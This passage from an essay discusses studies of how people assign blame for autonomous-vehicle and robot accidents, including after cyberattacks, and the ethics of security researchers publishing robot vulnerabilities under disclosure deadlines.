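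Participants blamed the autonomous system more than the human in five of the six incidents. The difference appeared only after accidents, not near misses. In the sixth incident, which involved pedestrians near a stopped bus, they blamed the human more. The researchers suspected that people expect a human driver to work out that passengers may cross the road, but expect a machine to react faster to sudden events.

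They tested this on another 200 people with four incidents, each in a version with clear warning signs and one without. In one incident, a pedestrian either faced the road before stepping out or faced away and stepped backwards. Participants blamed the human driver more when there were clear signs and the machine more when there were none. The effect was small (p = 0.032), but it suggests that people blame a driver for failing to do what they think that kind of driver does well. If they overestimate a robot's reflexes, they will blame it for accidents it could not have avoided.

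Marcinkiewicz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and blame in autonomous vehicles*, studied blame after a cyberattack. In their first experiment, 163 people in Britain watched an animated journey in a self-driving car that ended with the dashboard malfunctioning, and all of them learned that this was a cyberattack. Beforehand, they had seen a rating of the car's readiness for attacks (0.8, 3.0 or 4.8 stars out of 5). Afterwards, they read that the company had responded either well or badly.

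Participants who read about a bad response agreed more strongly that the company was most to blame for the attack happening (p = 0.002). The readiness rating made no significant difference to that judgement (p = 0.11). The control condition would suggest the reverse, because preparation might have prevented the attack and the later response could not have. Participants may have taken a bad response as a sign that the company had been careless all along, which is reasonable up to a point. They may also simply have been angry with the company.

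Everyone in the experiment knew about the attack, so the experiment cannot show whether people blame the company less when they learn that its robot was hacked. To test this directly, researchers could show two groups the same accident, tell one group that an attacker caused it and the other that the software failed, and compare how much each group blames the company.

People may also blame users. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Not in Control, but Liable?*, found that people held occupants of driverless cars responsible because they expected the occupants to foresee what might happen, not because they thought the occupants had more control. For the same reason, people might blame a resident for agreeing to be served by a robot. But being able to foresee that robots sometimes fail is a poor reason to blame a resident who could not have chosen a safer one.

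*Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) reports a poll of robotics professionals at the 2020 European Robotics Forum. In it, 86 per cent said that robot vendors or the firms that install robots should be responsible for cyber-incidents, and 14 per cent said the end user should be. The number of respondents is unknown.

These results cannot establish who deserves blame, since a majority may blame the wrong person. They are better evidence of whom people will blame after an accident. A manufacturer that apologises well may escape criticism it deserves, and a care home should expect to defend its staff. The findings can also reveal inconsistent standards. Someone who blames a machine but not a human for the same manoeuvre has to identify a relevant difference between them.

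### Researchers who publish flaws

A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw normally reports it privately to the manufacturer so that it can be repaired before it becomes public. If the manufacturer does not reply, the researcher must either stay silent, which leaves owners unaware of the danger, or publish, which also informs attackers.

Mayoral-Vilches defends a 90-day deadline, after which the researcher publishes the vulnerability whether or not a fix exists. He argues that without a deadline, manufacturers have little reason to hurry. For robots made by ABB, he reports an average of about 1,500 days from disclosure to repair, although some repairs took only 14 days. He also describes researchers who receive legal threats or no credit for their work. His own company, Alias Robotics, introduced the policy he defends, but the long delays are a good reason to have some deadline.

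Unitree and SharkNinja both left security flaws open for months, then acted on them within weeks of researchers making them public. This suggests that publicity helps get flaws fixed, though both companies may already have been working on repairs.

The security researcher Eric Rescorla questioned in 2005 whether finding and disclosing flaws does much good. If a product has many flaws, removing one barely improves it, and attackers might never have found that one. This objection has probably become weaker for robots, because AI tools now find flaws quickly and a researcher can no longer assume that a discovery will stay secret.

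A researcher cannot escape responsibility by saying that only the attacker chose to misuse the publication. The manufacturer makes the same excuse in variant B, and the same test applies. Because the researcher has good reason to expect misuse, their responsibility depends on whether they took reasonable care to prevent it. Releasing a working attack on a care robot on the first day would not be reasonable care, but warning owners after months of unanswered messages usually would be.

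A researcher has useful options between silence and full publication. If the manufacturer does not answer, the researcher can go to a national cybersecurity agency, which may be harder to ignore. The researcher can also warn owners first and publish the technical details once a fix is available, so that other engineers can learn from the mistake and check the repair.

A fixed 90-day disclosure deadline will not suit every flaw. If attackers are already using a flaw, owners need a warning at once. If the manufacturer is cooperating and needs another month to check that the patch will not make a walking robot fall, waiting may be safer. A manufacturer that has not replied gives the researcher no such reason to wait.

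Researchers did not create the flaw, so their duty is weaker than the manufacturer's. But if a researcher had known about the flaw in variant B for a year and told nobody, the resident's family could fairly ask why. Fear of a lawsuit might be a good answer, in which case much of the blame for the silence would belong to the company that threatened to sue.
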